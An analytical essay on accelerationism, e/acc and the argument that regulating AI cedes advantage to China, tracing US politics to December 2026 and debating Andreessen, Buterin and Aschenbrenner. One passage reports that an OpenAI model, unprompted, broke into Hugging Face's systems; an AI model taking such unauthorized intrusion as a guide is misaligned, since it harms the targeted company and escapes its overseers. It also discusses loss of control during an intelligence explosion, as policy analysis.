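# Accelerationism and the argument that regulating AI hands the advantage to rival powers

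## The race argument and its four premises

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological and economic change rather than let the state slow or steer it. Its best-known current branch, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began online in 2022, and its supporters want AI and energy use to grow without restriction. The race argument is separate but often accompanies accelerationism. According to this argument, a country that regulates AI will fall behind a rival that does not, so it should leave AI alone or regulate only if the rival does the same. In American politics, the rival is almost always China. Someone who fears AI can still accept the race argument.

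Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train and run these models with compute, meaning chips and the electricity that powers them. The larger stakes come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. IBTimes UK reported in *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits, so "superintelligence" in new US government documents can mean any AI.

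### The argument in numbered form

1. Advanced AI gives whoever leads in it a very large advantage.
2. A rival is pursuing that lead and will not slow down if the other country does.
3. Regulation slows the regulated country enough to lose it the lead.
4. Being overtaken is worse than the harms that regulation would prevent.

Conclusion: the country should not regulate AI, or should do so only together with the rival.

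Politicians rarely state all four premises, and premise 1 comes up most often. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, Senator Jim Banks said that the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and hold the military advantage. Leaders of the Hoover Institution's Prosperity Program make a fuller argument in an essay. They argue that China is advancing fast, that other countries will not pause while America debates, and that restrictive rules would drive talent and investment abroad. Their historical example is nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories and within decades was outmatched and lost territory. The analogy supports premises 1 and 4, since it shows that adopting a technology late can be ruinous. It gives much less support to premise 3, because resisting railways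 is very different from asking railway companies to report accidents.

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, splits the argument into three assumptions: that a lead will last, that oversight seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. These correspond roughly to premises 1, 3 and 4, and he rejects all of them. None matches premise 2 because he deliberately leaves aside whether the race is real and whether cooperation would be better. His point about lasting leads makes premise 1 more precise, since an advantage that a follower can erase in a few months is worth far less than one that lasts.

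Premise 4 also hides a multiplication. Suppose a rule raises the probability of being overtaken by Δp, being overtaken would do damage C, and the rule prevents expected damage H. The race argument defeats the rule only if

Δp × C > H.

If being overtaken would be a hundred times worse than the harm a testing rule prevents, the rule is still worth having as long as it raises the chance of being overtaken by less than one percentage point. The proponent therefore has to show both that losing to China would be terrible and that this particular rule makes losing appreciably more likely. The proponent can reply that a domestic rule prevents less harm if a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, since a loss of control in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans too.

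### How strong a conclusion

In its strong form, the argument rules out any binding regulation, so it needs premise 3 to hold for every rule, however light. Abiri criticizes a similar view, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed is always worth more to national security than the risk reduction oversight could bring. But most of the people he quotes object to "excessive", "onerous" or "European-style" rules. Hardly anyone defends excessive regulation, so the disagreement is over which rules are excessive.

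The moderate form accepts light rules, or one national set of rules in place of fifty state ones. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, for example, recommends light regulation because of China. It holds that existing discrimination, copyright and consumer law already covers much of what new rules would address, but it accepts narrow statutes, such as one against sexually explicit deepfakes. The Hoover essay likewise calls for clear guidelines and tests for fairness and reliability. Some of the case for uniform rules is unrelated to China, since complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive even without foreign rivals.

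In its conditional form, the argument permits rules, even severe ones, provided the rival adopts them too. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, came close to this position in November 2026. CBS News reported in *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* that he called for guardrails but said they had to be global, because the outcome would be "obvious" if American companies accepted them and China did not. He also said the United States could stay competitive with guardrails in place, so he fits this form only partly. The conditional form is consistent with premise 2, since a rival that would ignore unilateral restraint might still slow down under an agreement. The strong form follows from the four premises only if no workable agreement is available.

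Fitzpatrick applied the same reasoning to companies. He said they want Congress to regulate them because a firm that adopts guardrails alone loses to a competitor that doesn't. States have no common government that could regulate them all, so the same reasoning leads them either to sign a treaty or to refuse to regulate.

### Which rules

"Regulation" covers measures that differ enormously in how much time they could cost a developer.

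| Kind of rule | What it requires of developers | Where delay could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans or facts about a model | Staff time; details that competitors can use |
| Testing and incident reporting | Test models or admit auditors; tell the authorities when something goes wrong | Waiting for results, if tests must precede release |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or release | Queues and refusals |
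| Limits on use | Keep AI out of particular uses | Lost sales in those uses; little effect on research |
| Pacing | Increase frontier capabilities more slowly | The delay is the purpose |
| Moratorium | Halt some kind of development, for a set time or until conditions are met | All of the work stops |

Premise 3 is true almost by definition for a long, one-sided moratorium on frontier training, but it needs evidence for incident reporting. Public argument often conflates the two. The clearest example of someone distinguishing them is Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. On 15 September 2026, he rejected a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China", but in the same exchange he endorsed independent auditors and transparency from developers, as Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

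The White House has been less accommodating towards light rules when states write them. A Utah Republican's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let mistreated whistleblowers sue them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration sent the state senate's Republican leader a letter in February 2026 saying it was "categorically opposed". The bill then died in the senate. The quoted line does not mention China, so the episode is evidence about the administration's tolerance for state rules, and only indirectly about the race argument.

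### The argument in American politics

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made an early and influential version of the race argument while he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. Schmidt (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 February that the threat of Chinese technological leadership was "a national crisis". He said China could pass the United States in AI within a decade, and that first-mover advantages would then make it hard to catch up. These claims cover premise 1 and half of premise 2. Schmidt used them to argue for a bigger role for government, including a 40 percent tax credit for domestic chip factories, $12 billion over five years for microelectronics, and public access to compute for researchers. Fear of China can evidently support more government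 action as well as less. He directed his complaint about regulation at Europe, calling the transparency requirements in the European Union's draft AI law "very harmful to Europe" (Techzine, *Ex-Google CEO says EU's AI bill is a big setback for Europe*).

In 2023 the leading AI companies were still asking for strong rules. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He nevertheless argued, as Abiri records, that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries, using the race argument against a moratorium but not against rules in general.

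Altman then shifted his emphasis to competition with rival powers. By December 2024 he was telling Fox Business that the United States had to lead because adversaries would use the technology, and in May 2025 he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Between those statements, OpenAI told the federal government in a submission that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's position. Google used its submission to ask for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws, for frontier models.

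The new administration had already taken up the theme. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, whose requirements he called a threat to American technological leadership. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and warned of authoritarian governments that use AI for military and surveillance purposes. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

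Attempts to turn the argument into law have mostly targeted state regulation. Supporters of a ten-year bar on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it. The press also called this bar a "moratorium", though it would have halted regulation rather than development. The House passed it in May 2025, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count does not show why each senator voted as they did, but appeals to the race were not enough to pass the measure even in a Republican chamber.

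Trump then tried by executive order. In December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year bar on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covered only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

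The politics became more complicated that month when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had, without instruction from a person, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump said his administration was weighing controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). By September Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

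The Republican leadership answered with the race argument. Johnson told CNN on 13 September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump conceded to reporters in Ireland the same day that some regulation was needed, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He stated premise 1 when he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins." *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports his remarks.

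Johnson told reporters that companies should slow down if they wanted to, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, took the same position, as Phifer (2026) noted in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. This is an odd addition to Johnson's version of the race argument, because if China keeps going, a slowdown gives up the same lead whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. One can defend the position by saying that firms would judge the right pace better than legislators, or could speed up again faster, but those arguments are about who is competent to regulate and would apply even without a rival.

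### The position in December 2026

The 3 November elections shifted the balance in Congress toward the Democrats, who will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and ban the development of superintelligence, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue). Trump can veto any of this, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override him.

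Some AI companies now support regulation. In a November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on advanced models that fail safety requirements, IBTimes UK reported. The wider industry wants less regulation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington panel on 1 December, the head of the trade group CCIA accepted that AI needs more oversight but called for a harmonised national approach. The Utah legislator behind HB 286 objected to any three-year freeze on state laws, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

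The race argument puts pressure even on politicians who reject its conclusion. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* describes Chinese analysts who expect that a Congress willing to slow American developers will also try to slow Chinese ones, by cutting off chips and the tools to make them, to avoid being accused of handing China a victory by default. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, already support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. Such restrictions are a way for Washington to act on premise 2 without a treaty, by trying to slow a rival that will not slow down of its own accord.

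## Accelerationism from Nick Land to e/acc

Accelerationists were calling for speed decades before Washington worried about Chinese AI, and the earliest of them hoped it would end capitalism. Later writers often cite a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about the world market. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from it. Deleuze and Guattari suggested going further in, because the market was already dissolving old borders, customs and loyalties (they called this "deterritorialization") and perhaps had not yet dissolved enough. In an 1848 speech, Marx had similarly supported free trade because he thought it would hasten the social revolution.

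The critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent, later coined the name "accelerationism" for *Anti-Oedipus* and for 1970s work by Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard, according to e-flux. In a passage that Monoskop reproduces, he summed up their attitude to capitalism as "the worse the better". In *Malign Velocities*, Noys rejects the idea that the only way out of capitalism is to take it further. The idea is weak where it assumes that intensifying capitalism leads out of it, since a more intense capitalism might break down but might also just carry on.

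### Land and his critics on the left

Nick Land, a British philosopher who worked in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick, gave up on finding a way out of capitalism. His 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains his view through two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting changes in temperature to keep it steady. Capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which commerce pays for industry, industry produces more to sell, and each round enlarges the next. In Land's view, this loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

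Land adds that the loop moves faster than institutions can deliberate. Faster change leaves them less time to decide, and by the time a society agrees that it must act, events have moved on. He predicts this without giving any reason why people should welcome it. The prediction also looks too sweeping. As the scientist Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), people have given up or restricted asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, even where the industries were very profitable. Land could answer that none of those products helped to invent its own successor.

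In 2013 two left-wing writers, Williams and Srnicek, argued for accelerating technology without capitalism. In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, they accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, because capitalism moves fast but only in directions set by profit. They cite patent wars and endless versions of the same gadgets. They also note that Keynes predicted a three-hour working day in 1930, whereas work has since spread into the rest of life. They propose taking over the existing infrastructure and running it by planning, with economic models and computer networks. One of their examples is Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to manage an economy through cybernetics. They concede that it failed, and blame the political and technical limits of its time.

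Land dismisses Williams and Srnicek's project because he thinks anything able to keep speeding society up is essentially capital. That settles the dispute by definition, but whether a planned economy could out-innovate a market one is an empirical question, and Cybersyn is weak evidence that it could. Williams and Srnicek are at least clear that technology alone will not deliver what they want, and that somebody has to win the political argument about its use.

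### e/acc and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism draws more on physics than on Marx. A user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, after late-night online conversations during the pandemic among engineers frustrated with big technology companies. Nadia Asparouhova reports in *Tech Strikes Back*, a history of the movement in The New Atlantis, that Jezos wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against his will, that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left a big technology company to start his own.

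*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in Verdon's newsletter, gives the movement's own account of its physics. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", in which matter reorganizes itself to extract energy from its environment. According to the notes, the universe therefore exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. On this account, life spreads because many organisms consume more free energy than one does. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation because it finds patterns that lead to new resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that assigns resources to the useful ones. The movement aims to reach the end point, the "technocapital singularity", sooner by following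 the "will of the universe".

The physics supports less than this. The notes appeal to a family of results about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. In its simplest form, the relation is

P(process) / P(same process in reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that releases a lot of heat is thus very unlikely to run backwards. But the formula compares a process with its own reversal. To compare two different futures, one also needs to know how easily matter can reach each of them, and the one that disperses more energy need not be the likelier. Nor does dispersing energy single out minds: a forest fire turns free energy into heat far faster than the forest does.

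Even if the physics were right, the universe's tendency towards something would not be a reason to want it. A reader made this objection in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but he should still treat her. An overwhelming tendency would also not need supporters. If it does need them, appealing to the universe's will gives them no additional reason to support it.

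An e/acc supporter can respond in two ways. They can drop the appeal to physics and say that more intelligence and more life are good in themselves, which is a moral claim that needs defending like any other. Or they can read the tendency as a warning that societies which stop growing will lose to those that don't. This second response gives people a reason they can recognize, but it makes speed a means of survival, which brings e/acc close to the race argument.

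E/acc does not insist that people survive in their present form, so what counts as good in itself matters a great deal. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon is among those who expect intelligence to move into machines in order to reach the stars. The notes dismiss the worry that such machines might be clever but feel nothing, on the ground that unconscious intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. The thermodynamics does not imply this, since the formula contains heat and temperature but no term for experience. If the claim is wrong, the process could replace everyone with efficient systems that have no inner life, which would be a disaster even for someone who cares only about consciousness.

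e/acc's founders do not reject all safety work. Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord have both said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, according to The New Atlantis, and Bayeslord calls it "reliability engineering". They object to fear as a guide to policy, and to anyone who would use fear to gain control.

### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is among the best-known investors to take an interest in e/acc. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) promises every child an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist an AI collaborator, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will make better decisions. He calls the fear that AI will choose to kill people "a profound category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than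 a toaster. This does not answer the worry about loss of control, because a system does not have to be alive to pursue an objective competently while its operators fail to correct it. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" when discussing its benefits but as mere code when discussing its dangers.

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), followed in October and covers technology in general. It names population, natural resources and technology as the three sources of growth. Andreessen argues that only technology can last as a source, because developed societies are losing population and natural resources are limited. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who describes people as hosts to the machine, but writes instead that "it serves us". He would like the human population to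 reach 50 billion or more, with further growth on other planets. Land, Verdon and Andreessen all describe the same process of markets and machines reinforcing each other, but they disagree about whether people will still be in charge, or even present, at the end.

### The case against regulation

Together, Andreessen's essays and the e/acc notes contain an argument against regulation that does not depend on any foreign country:

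1. Knowledge of how best to use a technology lies scattered among millions of people, so no regulator can steer it well.
2. Delay costs lives that faster AI would have saved.
3. Large companies will capture any regulator and use it against smaller rivals.
4. Controls strict enough to work would put dangerous power in a few hands.
5. Many competing AIs, some of them working on defense, will protect people better than a regulator would.

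Conclusion: governments should let developers build as fast as they can, and rely on existing criminal law to deal with misuse.

Andreessen takes the first premise from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can never gather the information that buyers and sellers hold. Verdon's circle adds that societies are chaotic systems and that regulators work from crude models of them. These are strong objections to officials choosing which AI products people should have. They are weaker against rules on harm, because producers learn from prices what buyers will pay but little about injuries to third parties. A requirement to report accidents even helps with Hayek's problem by collecting scattered knowledge that nobody would otherwise put together. If the future is too chaotic for regulators to predict, accelerationists cannot be confident that it will go well either.

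The second premise carries the most moral weight. Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. The medical point is only a partial answer, because medical tools may depend on general-purpose models that a frontier rule would delay. For the lives that AI might end, some arithmetic helps. Suppose faster AI would save L lives a year, and a delay of d years would lower the risk of human extinction by Δr. Counting only the N people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

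Δr × N > L × d.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Even if AI could prevent every one of those deaths, a one-year delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.075 points. Deaths during a delay are a real objection to it, but they settle the argument only if the risk is close to zero or delay would not reduce it. Andreessen claims that the risk is close to zero, and complains that those who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis. It is plausible that a pause would not reduce the risk if nobody did any useful safety research during it.

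A country can lift a pause on AI, which is ordinarily a reason to prefer it to a course that risks extinction. Accelerationists can reply that restrictions are also hard to reverse. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 plants by 2000, but America never built them. This is a good argument for giving rules an expiry date, but a much weaker one for having no rules.

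Andreessen illustrates regulatory capture with an old story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, bootleggers wanted the ban because it made them rich, and the bootleggers got what they wanted. He compares AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. His modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The biggest banks grew after it passed, but that does not show that the law caused their growth. The concern is fair for licensing, which Altman was requesting in 2023, since a license costs a startup proportionally more than it costs OpenAI. It applies less to a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which exempts everyone who trains below a very high compute threshold. Jacobs remarks that Andreessen, who accuses salaried safety researchers of bootlegging, has a financial interest of his own, since he makes more money the more AI succeeds.

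As for concentrated power, Andreessen argues that AI is only "math and code", so stopping its spread would take something like a world government watching every computer. This is a reasonable fear about small models that people can run at home. But frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips, and a government could supervise a few huge data centers without searching anyone's house. As hardware gets cheaper, the supervision would have to reach further, and his objection would get stronger. Power can also concentrate without regulation. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears that AI could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, hold down an entire country.

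The fifth premise depends on competition selecting for things that people value. Verdon's circle supports it with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. But fitness here means success at leaving descendants, so selection favors whatever spreads, whether or not people value it. Markets serve people fairly well because people are the customers. The link between competition and what people value would weaken if AI systems did most of the buying, working and fighting. Variety also helps a population only if the population survives its failed experiments.

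Buterin draws the uncomfortable conclusion that civilizations in which humans play a secondary role would outcompete those in which humans insist on control. Nielsen thinks this is too hasty, because people still hold the world chess championship even though chess programs have been far stronger than they are for years. But the organizers reserve the championship for people. That rule protects humans from competition with programs, and companies and armies have no equivalent.

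### Defensive acceleration

Buterin shares much of the accelerationist outlook. In the 2023 essay that Nielsen discusses, he calls the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high", and he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power. He treats AI as an exception because he sees it as a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Part of d/acc's appeal is political, because a free society can survive without a powerful protector where attack is difficult, as in mountainous Switzerland.

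Andreessen also wants AI used for cyberdefense and biological defense, and proposes cryptographic signatures to counter fake videos. But he expects defense to keep up if everyone builds as fast as possible, while Buterin thinks profit alone will not pick the right technologies. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin warns fellow enthusiasts for decentralized AI that where attack is easier than defense, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone setting himself up as their protector.

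d/acc has difficulties of its own. A model that finds flaws in software so that its owners can repair them will find the same flaws for a thief. Somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive enough to deserve priority, which brings back Hayek's problem. Nielsen likens safety to other public goods that markets undersupply, and notes that Buterin leaves open how to change the market's incentives.

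By 2025 Buterin was proposing regulation. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), he suggested legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Liability is compatible with decentralization, since courts can respond to harms without planning an industry. The soft pause fits the rest of d/acc much less well, because it would need a global or nearly global authority over chips. Optimism about technology is compatible with wanting limits on it. Marcus, the founder of two AI companies, makes this point in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, arguing that an optimist should work on the risks instead of treating people who notice them as the enemy.

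### Speed without a rival

Accelerationism does not depend on rivalry with China. Its appeals to growth, cures and the supposed will of the universe would still be reasons for speed if the world had only one country. The race argument does depend on a rival, so without China, someone who opposed regulation only because of that rivalry could support licensing or a pause.

The two positions can support different policies, even on competition with China. An accelerationist who wants as much intelligence as possible, wherever it arises, has no obvious reason to withhold chips from Chinese developers. They may also want companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone run or modify a model. Someone who wants America to stay ahead has a reason to favor export controls and secrecy, and may accept a good deal of state direction, as Schmidt did.

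Andreessen combines accelerationism with the argument about rival powers. He calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", and borrows his strategy from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." He wants American companies, scientists and governments to work "in concert" to dominate the field everywhere, eventually including China. This is hard to reconcile with his use of Hayek. If central direction fails because planners lack knowledge, an AI program under the Communist Party's control should fall behind without any action by Washington. Hayek's argument is a weaker objection to American regulation than Andreessen supposes if China can win by central direction. He could reply that Chinese firms compete in markets too, or that a state can be bad at consumer products and good at surveillance and weapons. Both replies are plausible, but either would require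 him to give up the general claim that central control cannot work.

The combination has a practical advantage, because an official who has no interest in techno-capital may care a great deal about a foreign rival. In July 2023, Andreessen said that discussions in Washington changed once China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). Nielsen finds it ironic that people who justify building AGI by asking "but what if China did it first?" have already ceded much of their agency to something larger than any human being. His description is close to Land's picture of a process that nobody steers.

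e/acc itself had no program to carry out, and early in 2024 The New Atlantis described it as a "cultural mirror" for people who build things. Andreessen's firm did have one, and has continued to combine speed with rivalry. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Andreessen compared it to the Soviet Union's first satellite, according to Fortune (2025). That April his partner Anjney Midha said of the race with China, "We must win." Midha told Semafor (2025) that American companies should pursue growth instead of holding back over possible misuse, because people everywhere will choose American tools if they are the best. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued the conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) had discussed the manifesto.

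The firm's case for open models shows how far it has changed the race argument to fit accelerationism. In April 2026 a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) blamed the Biden administration for favoring closed models while DeepSeek's open ones spread through American companies and universities. On this view, countries are racing to have the world's devices run on models that carry their own values. The same post calls secrecy a delusion, arguing that Google and OpenAI employ too many Chinese nationals to keep secrets. Someone who believed in the race and accepted that claim could just as easily demand tighter security.

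## What a country would lose by coming second

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the race has a finish line, meaning that the first country to reach some level of AI would gain an advantage nobody else could undo. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as one large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the idea of a race makes little sense without such an advantage. Nobody talks of a GDP race, because a country with lower output can catch up later, and several weaker countries can together resist the leader.

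Most leads in AI are much smaller than this. A developer whose best model is a few months ahead has a temporary lead. A country whose companies sell most of the world's AI has a commercial lead, which brings profits and some influence over customers. A country whose factories, hospitals and ministries use AI well has a lead in adoption, even if it buys the models from abroad. A country that falls behind in any of these ways loses income and influence, but it keeps its independence and can try to catch up. Senator Banks's claim that the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy could refer to any of these leads, so it does not by itself show that coming second would be a catastrophe.

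### From automated research to military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a decisive lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He observes that AI research happens almost entirely on computers. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that once an AI matches the best human researchers, a developer could run the equivalent of about 100 million of them, compared with the few hundred people at a leading laboratory then. Human researchers were making algorithms roughly three times as efficient each year, or about half an order of magnitude. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit a decade of this progress, five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. This is the "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement in AI also improves the research that produces the next one.

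He concedes that several things would slow it down. The millions of researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a millionfold one. Any work that AI cannot do would also hold up the rest. If a fraction r of the work still takes people as long as before, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/r. Automating 70 percent of the work makes research at most 3.3 times faster, and a tenfold speedup requires automating at least 90 percent.

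New ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner replies that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, so each round of progress should more than offset the added difficulty of the next. He describes this as napkin math. The computing power available for experiments also grew enormously in those years, which may explain part of the improvement.

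The second half of Aschenbrenner's argument, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that a lead in superintelligence could decide a war. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In a very fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

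Since 2024, the first step of this argument has become more plausible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. This fits the start of Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, in which an automated engineer with blind spots makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027. But the timetable also requires a threefold speedup a year later and a tenfold one the year after. Coding agents are weak evidence for those later stages, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them. Measuring how much faster algorithms improve each year would be a better test than measuring how much code AI writes.

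### What six months would buy

The value of a lead depends heavily on how fast everyone is moving. The table applies Aschenbrenner's two rates of algorithmic progress, 0.5 and 5 orders of magnitude a year, to a six-month lead.

| | Gradual progress | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in algorithms per year | About 3 times | 100,000 times |
| Leader's edge with a six-month lead | 1.8 times | About 320 times |
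| Leader's edge if the follower copies everything a month late | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Years of ordinary military progress in six months | Half a year | About five years |

If AI progress were gradual, a follower could cancel the leader's edge by using about twice as many chips. That would not be enough in an intelligence explosion, because the gap would be half as large as the one Aschenbrenner sees between GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student.

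The third row shows how much depends on secrecy. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that American laboratories were so badly protected in 2024 that China could easily steal their methods, the most important of which could be explained in an hour's phone call. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third level, while only the fifth would stop a determined attack by a leading state. Followers can also catch up without theft by drafting, which means gaining from the leader's work in any way. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Drafting would help less in an intelligence explosion if the leader kept its best models to itself, and a thief would still need enough chips to use what it stole. Even so, a country that wants a decisive lead has at least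 as much reason to worry about its laboratories' security as about regulation.

The last row raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive. Five years of ordinary military progress is far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq, and building a lead that large would take two or three years at a tenfold pace. His claim therefore depends on sudden new weapons, such as hacking that disables an army before anyone has built a robot factory. The leader would also have to use them quickly, because the follower might begin its own explosion six months later.

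Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a country whose AI is at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one whose AI is at level 29. They add that the rival could sabotage the leader's data centers, and that the leader must keep control of its own AI to dominate anyone. An intelligence explosion makes that control harder to keep, because it leaves so little time to check each new system before it builds the next.

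### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

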